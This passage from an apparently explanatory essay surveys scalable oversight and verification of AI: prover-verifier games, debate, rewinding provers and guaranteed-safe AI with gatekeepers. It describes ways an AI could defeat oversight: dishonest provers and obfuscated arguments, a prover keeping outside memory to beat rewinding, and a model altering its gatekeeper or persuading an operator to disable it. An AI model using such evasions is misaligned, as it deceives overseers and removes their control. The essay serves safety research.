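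The sneaky prover does much the same job as the component of CEGIS that finds counterexamples. It looks for wrong solutions that the current verifier accepts. Each one is a counterexample to the verifier, and is certain to be genuine because the right answers are known. Later verifiers train on examples from all the earlier rounds. But as in adversarial training, a failed search doesn't prove that no counterexample exists, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are far from complete. The method also needs known answers for training, and these are missing for the hardest work people want to check.

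Training in the game left the prover less accurate than training only for right answers, a loss that the researchers call the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at about 60% and 80%. They try to avoid the tax by dividing the prover's work between two models. They train a *solver* only to get right answers, then freeze it. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solutions so that the verifier can check them, and earns a reward only if it keeps the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which is given the right answer, tries to write convincing solutions that end in a wrong answer.

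Their theorem describes the game's *equilibria*, in which the verifier chooses its strategy first, the translators respond as well as possible, and no player could do better by changing. It states that the players are in equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

- the translator always keeps the solver's answer,
- the verifier fully accepts the translator's solution whenever the answer is right,
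- the verifier gives no credit to any solution with a wrong answer.

The main step of the proof is that an equilibrium verifier must classify every solution it receives correctly, because a perfect verifier would. Suppose it would still give some credit to a wrong solution z that nobody has submitted. The sneaky translator could then earn more by submitting z, so the players were not in equilibrium. For the same reason, a translator that changed the solver's answer could earn more by keeping it.

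This argument assumes the sneaky translator can submit any solution, including one that training would never find. Real translators are neural networks, and training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The theorem therefore shows that the game rewards the right behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained verifier has a false acceptance rate of zero.

Kim and Lee tested the game with small models, using Llama-2-7b for the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time, the solver with its translator 56.9%, and a prover trained in the ordinary game 22.3%. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. The ordinary prover may have scored lower partly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution. The sneaky translator needed more training to succeed in the second round than in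 the first, which suggests the verifier had become harder to exploit. The translated solutions generally became shorter and better organised, but no one tested whether people could check them more accurately.

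## Debate and interactive proofs with human judgment as an oracle

A trained grader's error rate comes from tests on past examples, but a learner's outputs can become unlike those examples. Some researchers have looked for guarantees that hold against any learner, even when the task depends partly on human judgment. They treat human judgment as an *oracle*, a source of answers that one can query but not inspect, and don't try to prove anything about the people who judge. They ask how a verifier can check a conclusion that rests on millions of the oracle's answers while requesting only a few.

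### Interactive proofs

In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weak verifier, who then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. The proof is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of every true claim. Its *soundness error* is the highest probability with which any prover can convince the verifier of any false claim. This is a worst case over provers and false claims, whereas a false acceptance rate is an average. The probability depends only on the verifier's random choices.

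Suppose a prover claims that two long formulas, both polynomials in x of degree at most 100, are equal for every x. The verifier picks a random whole number from 1 to a million and evaluates both formulas there. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than 100 values of x, so a false claim passes this single check with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

Complexity theorists proved that a single prover can convince a fast verifier of the answer to any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomically long time. Their proof works by rewriting these problems as claims about polynomials.

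The method fails when the problem depends on a person's judgment. The rewritten problem includes points that lie between the real questions, such as what a lawyer thinks of clause 3.7 in a contract whose clauses have only whole numbers, and the lawyer has no answer. A result *relativises* if it holds whatever oracle the prover and verifier can use. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) notes that the single-prover theorem does not relativise. It also cites researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), who hold that only results that relativise are relevant to AI safety.

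Even these results do not establish whether the oracle is right. If a lawyer would wrongly approve a clause, a sound proof can show only that the lawyer would approve it.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) adds a second prover to get a result that relativises. Two AI models, here called Alice and Bob, each give an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides who won, and one model's gain is the other's loss.

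Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large question this way. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to split her total, and says four are below 8 and three are between 8 and 15. Bob knows the second range contains only 11 and 13, so he challenges it. Alice splits again, with one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second range. She then claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob challenges 14–15, and Alice says 15 is prime. The judge only needs to check that the totals add up and that 15 is 3 × 5.

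If the total is false, at least one part is false, so Bob always has something to challenge. For numbers up to 2⁶⁰, the same debate takes 60 splits and still ends with a single number.

Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly, even when the judge is only a fast algorithm. Every problem in PSPACE can be written in the form "there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a next move such that…", and the debaters play the moves. The judge only asks the oracle real questions, so the theorem still holds relative to any oracle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that, for any problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of places the judge needs to read in the debate grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

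Neural certificates fit a two-turn debate. Alice names the weights, Bob names a state, and the judge checks whether the certificate violates its conditions at that state. Unlike an exhaustive verifier, the judge relies on Bob to find a counterexample if there is one.

Debate's weak point is that the judge relies on each model to expose the other's errors. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable models with the right incentives, and that one of them must be truthful. If the two models share a mistake or cooperate, the judge hears no objection.

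Irving and colleagues tested debate on handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not fake. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels from a debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Some of the gain may be because the classifier chose between only two digits in a debate but among ten when the pixels were random.

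Later experiments used language models as both debaters and judges. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), these experiments gave some signs that debate leads to more accurate verdicts on standard datasets.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a more serious problem from experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could locate the error. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*.

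Their simplest example is the number RSA-2048, which has 617 digits and is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it has factors without finding them. Suppose Alice claims it has none. She splits the possible factors into two ranges and says neither contains one. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range, but he would have to be able to factor the number to know which. If he guesses at each split, he has to be right about a thousand times in a row to reach the smaller factor. Otherwise the debate ends at a number that isn't a factor, and Alice wins.

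Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, because the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments were harder to recognise, and Barnes and Christiano describe a general method for constructing them. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true otherwise. After many such steps, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

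Honest arguments can look like obfuscated ones. One honest argument tree had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree written out, and an error in any of many places could have undermined the whole argument. A dishonest opponent can say "there must be a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it", which is what an honest opponent says about an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be trustworthy only for arguments that are small enough to search, or robust enough that they fail only if they contain many errors.

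One response is to have the debaters write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, shows that an honest debater with limited computing power can then always win. The 2018 theorem instead let the honest debater simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real model can do. For a large piece of software, writing out the argument would mean documenting how and why every part works. The judge still reads only a little of it, but the debaters can no longer focus on one part and leave the rest unwritten.

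### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to keep the zooming in. In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob no longer has to find Alice's error:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
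4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge.

Bob's probabilities at one level imply a probability for the claim above, and at the bottom level the person's verdict replaces them. Alice gains points if Bob's earlier probability was wrong in the direction she said, and loses points if it was wrong in the other.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true but rejects her main claim because one of them must be false. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. If a person then judges it, she gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. It is true nine times out of ten, so she gains nothing on average, and hiding the error from Bob doesn't help her if she can't find it either.

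Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with not much more computing power who can keep her from gaining by lying, on average over the questions. Training still has to find such a Bob. The computation required also grows with the number of subclaims q at each level, by a factor of 2³ᑫ. With ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, so q has to be small.

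An honest Alice can win only if she knows the right answer to every subclaim that might come up and her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε.

If 800 of 1,200 studies of a drug find that it works, at least 200 of those 800 would have to be wrong to erase the majority. If each is wrong with probability ε, the expected number of wrong ones is 800ε. The chance that 200 or more are wrong is therefore at most 4ε, even if their errors are correlated, which makes the argument 4-stable. But if a proof depends on all 1,200 of its steps, and each is wrong with probability ε, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 1,200ε.

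Long chains of reasoning therefore require a lot of computation. A proof with about a million steps can be split in half 20 times, and each split is 2-stable because both halves must be right. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of only 1/2²¹, or about one two-millionth. Bob must keep a liar's payoff below that. By the theorem's bound, this multiplies his computation by more than four trillion, even though the debaters could have written out the whole proof in about a million steps.

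Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious of conclusions that depend on a precise combination of many uncertain judgments, and acknowledge that their method rejects all unstable arguments because it can't tell true ones from false ones. Three of the co-authors found and fixed a mistake in the main theorem of the first version, which had defined stability incorrectly. UK AISI lists further open problems, including that the new method has no place for counterarguments and that an honest Alice has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pick.

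### When every answer matters

Chen and colleagues wanted to do without the second debater, because people need oversight most when they don't know whether they can trust any model. This is impossible in general, because some computations with an oracle have no efficient single-prover check, as Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*.

Suppose a computation makes a million yes-or-no queries to the oracle and outputs "safe" only if every answer is yes. In one world, all the answers are yes, and in another, the answer to one randomly chosen query is no. A dishonest prover in the second world can behave exactly as an honest prover would in the first. The verifier notices a difference only if it makes that one query to the oracle itself. If it makes 1,000 queries, it has a 0.1% chance of doing so, and more conversation with the prover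 doesn't improve its chances.

Barbara and colleagues show that the number of questions the verifier asks must grow in proportion to the length of the computation, even if the liar has limited computing power. This result doesn't apply to debate, because an honest Bob could point to the bad answer.

The theorem assumes an oracle whose answers are random, so that knowing some of them reveals nothing about the others. Human judgment has more structure. Chen and colleagues show that if an oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, then under some cryptographic assumptions a verifier needs to ask it only one question. They see this as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn, but nobody has shown that human judgment is such an oracle.

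### Computations that tolerate some wrong answers

The other way to avoid this problem is to consider only computations whose output doesn't depend on every answer. Chen and colleagues call a computation *ε-robust* if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers can't alter the output. They consider this natural for human judgment. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that changes with a few of their answers isn't very reliable anyway.

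If a computation is 1%-robust, a prover can support a false output only by giving false answers to more than 1% of the questions. The verifier picks 300 questions at random and puts them to the person. The chance that it misses every false answer is less than 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The verifier needs 300 questions for this bound whether the computation has ten thousand or ten billion.

The arithmetic is the same as for testing a certificate at random states, but robustness adds the assumption that errors this rare are harmless.

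The theory also lets the honest prover consult the oracle as often as it likes. If the oracle is a person, an AI system can't ask them ten billion questions and would have to predict most of the answers. If its predictions are right 99% of the time, the person would agree with all 300 sampled predictions only about 5% of the time, so a verifier that requires perfect agreement would usually reject an honest prover.

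The verifier can allow for this if the computation is robust enough to false answers. For example, if the output stays correct with up to 5% of answers false, the verifier could ask 300 questions and accept up to eight disagreements. The honest prover would pass more than 99% of the time, and a lying prover would pass less than 4% of the time.

### Rewinding the prover

Besides sampling the human answers, the verifier has to check the rest of the computation, because the prover might report every answer correctly but combine them wrongly. Once the answers are written down, the rest is ordinary logic, which standard interactive proofs can check.

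In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) have the prover record all the human answers and every later step, then encode the record with an error-correcting code. The encodings of any two different records differ in a large share of places, so a few random checks can expose even one false logical step. But if the prover falsifies one human answer and reasons correctly from it, the record is still consistent and only the person can reveal the lie, so the method still needs robustness.

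The record may have billions of entries, so the prover keeps it and the verifier asks for a few. A liar could exploit this by making up each entry to fit the questions so far. Cryptography can force the prover to commit to a record in advance. Guan and colleagues instead use the fact that the prover is an AI model on a machine that the verifier controls:

1. The prover works out the record, and the verifier saves the prover's complete state.
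2. The verifier asks for one entry.
3. It restores the saved state, so that the prover has no trace of the question, and asks for another.

Each reply can depend only on the saved state and the current question, so the replies behave like entries in a record that the prover fixed in advance, even if it never wrote one down. Barnes and Christiano had used a similar idea against ambiguity in debates, letting a debater question a saved copy of the opponent that didn't know what had been said since it was saved.

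The guarantee fails if the prover has any memory outside the restored state. If it can save a note to a file or leave a message with another program, it can look up the earlier questions after each rewind and adjust its replies. A language model agent with internet access or a shared workspace would have such memory.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on the classifier from the 2018 debate experiment. Their oracle returns whether the classifier labels six random pixels of an image as a given digit. The computation queries the oracle on many sets of pixels and outputs whether most answers are yes. The tests used 50 images and between 256 and 67 million (2²⁶) queries per image, with the soundness error set at 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

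The verifier needed a median of about 76 questions, regardless of the computation's size. These computations tolerated about 31% false answers, so 76 questions reduce the soundness error to about 0.69⁷⁶, which is less than one in a trillion. A 1%-robust computation would need about 2,800 questions for the same soundness error. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as running the whole computation, and the prover took about 60 times as long.

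A soundness error this small also removes the danger of retrying. A million attempts to prove a false claim would together have only about a one-in-a-million chance of success.

The experiment shows that the method runs, but it doesn't show much about overseeing AI. As Guan and colleagues note, a verifier could estimate a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many answers itself. They also chose images for which the computation was robust. The prover was a program written for the test. Saving and restoring a large language model before every question would add overhead that their analysis leaves out.

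The verifier also needs a description of the computation before it starts, including which questions to ask the oracle and how to combine the answers. Guan and colleagues have the verifier read this description once and reuse it for many inputs. A law firm might have a similar description, such as a checklist for every clause of a contract, but nobody has one for deciding whether a piece of alignment research is sound. If a checklist leaves out an important question, the proof won't reveal the gap.

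### A contract and a plan

Chen and colleagues use a long legal contract as their first example of work that is too expensive for people to check in full. Suppose the contract has 2,000 clauses and the client wants to know whether all are acceptable. If one clause gives away the client's patents, a prover can hide it by lying about that clause alone. A lawyer who reads 300 random clauses will miss it 85% of the time.

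Some legal questions are robust. Suppose a company counts as having "routinely" underpaid its staff if more than 5% of its payslips are too low, and in fact 20% are too low. A prover who denies the routine underpayment has to misreport at least 15% of the payslips, and a small sample will expose the lie. Whether the company ever paid a bribe is a less robust question, because the answer may depend on a single email.

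Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but it doesn't make the contract review robust. If 101 lawyers judge each of the 2,000 clauses, a prover can hide the bad clause by lying about 51 of the 202,000 answers, or 0.025%. The verifier would need about 12,000 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding a lie, while one lawyer could read every clause with 2,000 checks.

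A plan with one fatal step has the same structure. Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 steps for restarting a chemical plant, and one of them opens the wrong valve. A random check of 300 steps misses it 97% of the time. If safeguards mean that an accident requires three wrong steps, the plant is safer, but the check still misses all three about 91% of the time.

Debate works better here if Bob can find the fatal step, because an engineer then has to judge only the step he names. But if Alice can write a plan whose flaw neither of them can locate, Bob can only say that the plan is probably unsafe. A sensible judge might then reject it, but would have to reject many good plans for the same reason.

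*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) offers a way to check such plans without robustness or a second debater. The oracle digitally signs each answer, so the prover can't invent or change one. A verifier who trusts the signer can then check the conclusion quickly. For the chemical plant, though, an engineer would first have to judge and sign all 10,000 steps, so only the verifier would save time.

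All these methods also depend on how often people are wrong. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers a debate in which Bob may overrule the human answers on up to a share ε of questions. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds with that many errors. But the share of wrong answers depends on which questions are counted. People who are wrong about 1% of everyday questions might be wrong about most of the strange questions that trained debaters learn to ask.

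In a comment on Irving's essay, Wei Dai asks how anyone could measure ε without known right answers. Irving replies that larger teams with more time can sometimes provide better answers. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lower it a little. Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing", since it sets the allowance for human error by how large ε can be while the system still makes progress, rather than by how often people are wrong.

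## Proposals to certify advanced AI, and the objections

Debate and rewinding keep human judgment as the standard that an answer must meet. Some researchers would rather do what control engineers do, and prove before an AI system runs that it will not cause certain harms. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of such proposals. Its co-authors include Abate and Seshia, whose work on certificates and CEGIS came up earlier.

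A *guaranteed safe* AI system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world,
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable,
- a verifier, which produces evidence that the AI meets the specification in that world model.

The world model corresponds to the system model in certificate synthesis, but it may have to describe people and institutions as well as a machine. The best evidence is a formal proof or a proven limit on the probability of failure. It doesn't matter how the developers trained the AI, just as it doesn't matter how a learner found a certificate.

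Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't give enough confidence in powerful systems. ChatGPT, for example, went through months of evaluation, but users got past its safety precautions within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

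Their case rests on four premises:

1. People can specify the harm they want to prevent.
2. The world model is accurate enough.
3. A proof exists that the AI meets the specification in the model.
4. Someone can find and check that proof at an acceptable cost.

### Specifying harm

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves raise the hard case of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether "take two tablets" is harmful depends on the reader's weight, age and other medicines, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. Designers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

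One option is to replace harm with something measurable, such as hospital admissions. Admissions may correlate with harm in ordinary use but stop doing so once a system optimises for the measure, as the proxy scores diverged from the gold scores in the reward model experiments. A chatbot could reduce admissions by persuading sick people not to go to hospital.

Designers could also write the specification in logic but let a trained classifier decide what "harmful" means. A proof would then show that the AI never takes an action the classifier labels harmful. The proof would not cover harmful actions that the classifier accepts, and an AI that searches through many plans is likely to find some.

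Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies. A specification can be easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can define formally what it means to recognise a pedestrian in a picture, but engineers can require that a car not hit anyone. A cautious specification can forbid more than is harmful. The AI should also be able to satisfy it completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. AI systems can help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two drafts differ. Most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should aim for.

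The last reply is true, but it doesn't supply the missing specification. A company that trains a chatbot on human preferences also has an imperfect measure of harm, but it doesn't claim to have proved the chatbot safe. The other replies work best for machines with narrow tasks. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, where the specification only requires someone to list those pathogens.

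### Modelling the world

Many critics think the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier could not determine whether a molecule is toxic from even a perfect theory of physics alone, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the AI meets its specification for n steps in the model. The AI then meets it in the real world with probability at least

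(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. So the guarantee is only as good as the estimate of ε, and ε is hardest to estimate for situations that have never happened.

The model can also allow for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting it, and the verifier then checks every possibility in that range. A car's model, for example, might let a pedestrian step in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The car will then drive more cautiously than it needs to, which may be acceptable. The method doesn't work for a chatbot, because if the reader might do anything at all with an answer, almost any useful fact about chemistry or medicine fails the check.

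Another reply is that an AI can seriously threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, so accurate world models must be possible. But the AI's model may not be in a form that people can read or audit. Doing damage also takes less foresight than guaranteeing that none occurs. For example, an agent can delete a hospital's records without knowing anything about the patients.

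Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then look for false assumptions.

### What undecidability rules out

A system can be proved safe only if it is safe. If some prompt can make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, no one can prove that the chatbot never will. Developers can change the chatbot or try to prove that it fails rarely. Such a proof has to assume that prompts come from some fixed distribution, but attackers choose the prompts that work.

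*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes a more sweeping objection, based on two theorems from logic. By one of these, Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that behaviour.

Suppose, for instance, that a checker could tell whether any given program ever sends an email. For any program A, a second program can run A with its email access blocked and then send an email. This second program sends an email if and only if A finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

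Real computers are finite, so one can in principle check a given machine by going through all its states. But *Trakhtenbrot's theorem* shows that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across every possible finite hardware configuration.

Both theorems rule out a checker that gives the right verdict in every case, but engineers can still build one system together with its proof. A sound verifier can answer "unknown", and the engineers can then redesign the system until they can prove it safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that any single finite system can be checked in principle, but points out that this may take impossibly long in the worst case. Engineers can often design systems to avoid that worst case, as they do for neural networks with certified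 training.

The objection is stronger when developers hand over a finished system without a proof, because the verifier then has to analyze whatever training produced. A language model with limited input and output length is finite, so the obstacle is its size rather than undecidability, but the verifier will still most likely return "unknown".

Gumbau Mezquita describes self-modification as an update rule that turns each program into its next version. For some of these rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether an update preserves the program's safety status. Gumbau Mezquita infers that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

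This doesn't follow, as a small example shows. Call a program safe if it answers every input with a single digit. The update rule looks at the program's answers to the inputs 0 and 1:

- If both answers are the same digit, the next version gives the following digit as its answer to everything, with 0 following 9.
- Otherwise, the next version never answers.

The rule makes some safe programs unsafe, such as one that answers 0 to the input 0 and 1 to every other input. The rule meets the theorem's conditions, so no algorithm can predict its effect on every program. But under this rule, a program that starts by answering 0 to every input will then answer 1 to every input, then 2, and so on. Although this program's behaviour never stops changing, a one-line proof by induction shows that it is always safe.

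A self-modifying system can keep its safety guarantee if each update comes with a proof and a separate checker accepts the proof before the update takes effect. The system has to wait for the check, because otherwise an unverified version would be acting. It also has to give up good updates that it can't prove safe.

It also can't freely replace the checker. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If a new checker uses the same axioms as the old one, or stronger ones, the old axioms can't prove that everything it accepts is true. People would have to keep the old checker or judge the new one themselves.

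Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having AI systems supervise one another leads to an endless regress, because an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises and will also modify itself. A proof kernel is a counterexample, since it is small and never changes but can check proofs about programs far more complicated than itself. The argument is stronger against supervisors that only watch behaviour, because a system can act well in every case they examine and badly in the rest.

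### Machine-written proofs for software

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that proving even simple properties of software took a lot of expert work. They suggested that AI systems could do most of this work, while the program that checks the proofs could be a few hundred lines long. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann expected AI to bring formal verification into wide use in the same way.

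Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest success so far. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

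A *fuzz test* runs a library on many random inputs and checks for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that Anthropic converted these tests into formal specifications automatically. For example, "the program did not crash on these inputs" became "the program does not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes". The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing cannot cover them all.

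Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. A program with 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or more than 30 lines per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, and prepared fixes. Finding and fixing bugs was part of the work because a buggy program can't be proved safe.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out what the proofs cover:

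- *The code.* They cover 239 entry points, which are the places where the fuzz tests call the libraries. Code that the tests never reach can still have bugs.
- *The property.* The program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. It may still give wrong answers. A library that unpacks compressed files would pass if it returned an empty file every time.
- *The machine.* The proofs are about a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. Most servers and desktop computers use other processors and therefore run different machine code.

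Researchers are already working on some of these limits. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard, which is a much stronger claim than saying it never crashes. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, a more common type of processor that is harder to model. Both projects verify the compiled program, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler being correct.

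Crashes are easy to specify because they are wrong in almost any program. Other bugs break rules that the developers never wrote down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these *logic bugs* and notes that automated tools rarely detect them. For example, an online shop that accepts the same discount code twice has a logic bug even though it runs without crashing.

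Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty moves to choosing the specification and the model. In one case they discuss, Claude translated a software kit into Lean and found enough bugs for 16 sets of fixes. They welcome the result, but point out that a proof about such a translation doesn't show that the original code is correct.

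Programmers have languages for stating a missing software rule, such as "no order uses a code twice", but no such language exists for most of what a chatbot should and shouldn't do.

| | A library that reads files | A chatbot that gives advice |
|---|---|---|
| What must never happen | A crash or memory error | Harmful advice |
| What the world model must cover | A processor and an operating system | Readers and what they do next |
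| Whether the system has the property | Often, once someone fixes the bugs | Not if some prompt defeats it |
| Who has a proof | Claude, for 239 entry points | No one |

Claude's success therefore supports the premise about the effort proofs require, but only for claims that people already know how to write down. Making proofs easier to produce does little to support the premises about harm and the world model.

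### Certified components around uncertified models

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by leaving the AI uncertified and proving something about the equipment around it. Suppose a language model controls the pump on a water tank that holds 100 cubic metres. Water flows in at up to 6 cubic metres per minute, and the pump can remove up to 8. Every minute, the model proposes a pumping rate u, and a small program called a *gatekeeper* reads the water level L. It accepts the proposal only if

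L + 6 − u ≤ 100.

Otherwise it runs the pump at full speed. If L is 97 and the model proposes a rate of 1, the level could reach 102, so the gatekeeper overrides the model and the level is at most 95 a minute later.

The tank never overflows if it starts at or below 100. When the gatekeeper accepts a proposal, the rule above keeps the level within the limit. Otherwise, the level falls by at least 2. The proof doesn't depend on how the language model behaves, so it holds even if the model is malicious. Abate likewise describes the AI modules in such systems as black boxes, which engineers know only through their inputs and outputs.

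But the guarantee covers only overflow, so the model could still drain the tank every night and leave the town without water. The guarantee also fails if a storm brings in 12 cubic metres per minute, because a tank at 97 then overflows even with the pump at full speed. And the model must have no other way to affect the tank, such as changing the gatekeeper's code or persuading an operator to switch the gatekeeper off. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware.

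Their design for a self-driving car has two levels of protection. In conditions that the engineers have modelled, the car must meet a full set of rules. Monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and guarantees that the car meets a shorter list of rules, under weaker assumptions.

Certified components have worked on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

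The same approach can limit what an AI agent does on a computer. A gatekeeper can block every payment above £1,000 that lacks a manager's signature, and someone could prove that it always does so. But it can't determine whether a £900 invoice is fraudulent. It is even less useful when the output is advice, because the harm depends on what the reader does, and the gatekeeper has no rule for deciding which sentences to let through.

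### What became of Britain's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build gatekeepers of this kind. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that Dalrymple first directed and Ammann now leads. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could run useful systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams were working on the applications part of the programme.

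ARIA has since changed much of this. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing, storing and checking proofs.

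ARIA then dropped the next round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but now says that events have disproved this. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

By December 2026 ARIA was providing £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, including ones on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android phones. Among the earlier projects, a team working on medicine supply chains had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the processes. It was still working with companies to build and test AI tools. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge the new projects.

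Neural certificates remain part of the plan. ARIA has funded Abate's work on certifying AI agents and Giacobbe's project on supermartingale certificates. Ammann says neural certificates take far less work to check than to find, though the satellite tests showed this isn't always true.

Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. The programme is developing tools to help them by showing edge cases and hidden assumptions. AI systems will also help write the specifications, and one open question Ammann lists is how much the approach still depends on those systems being reliable and aligned.
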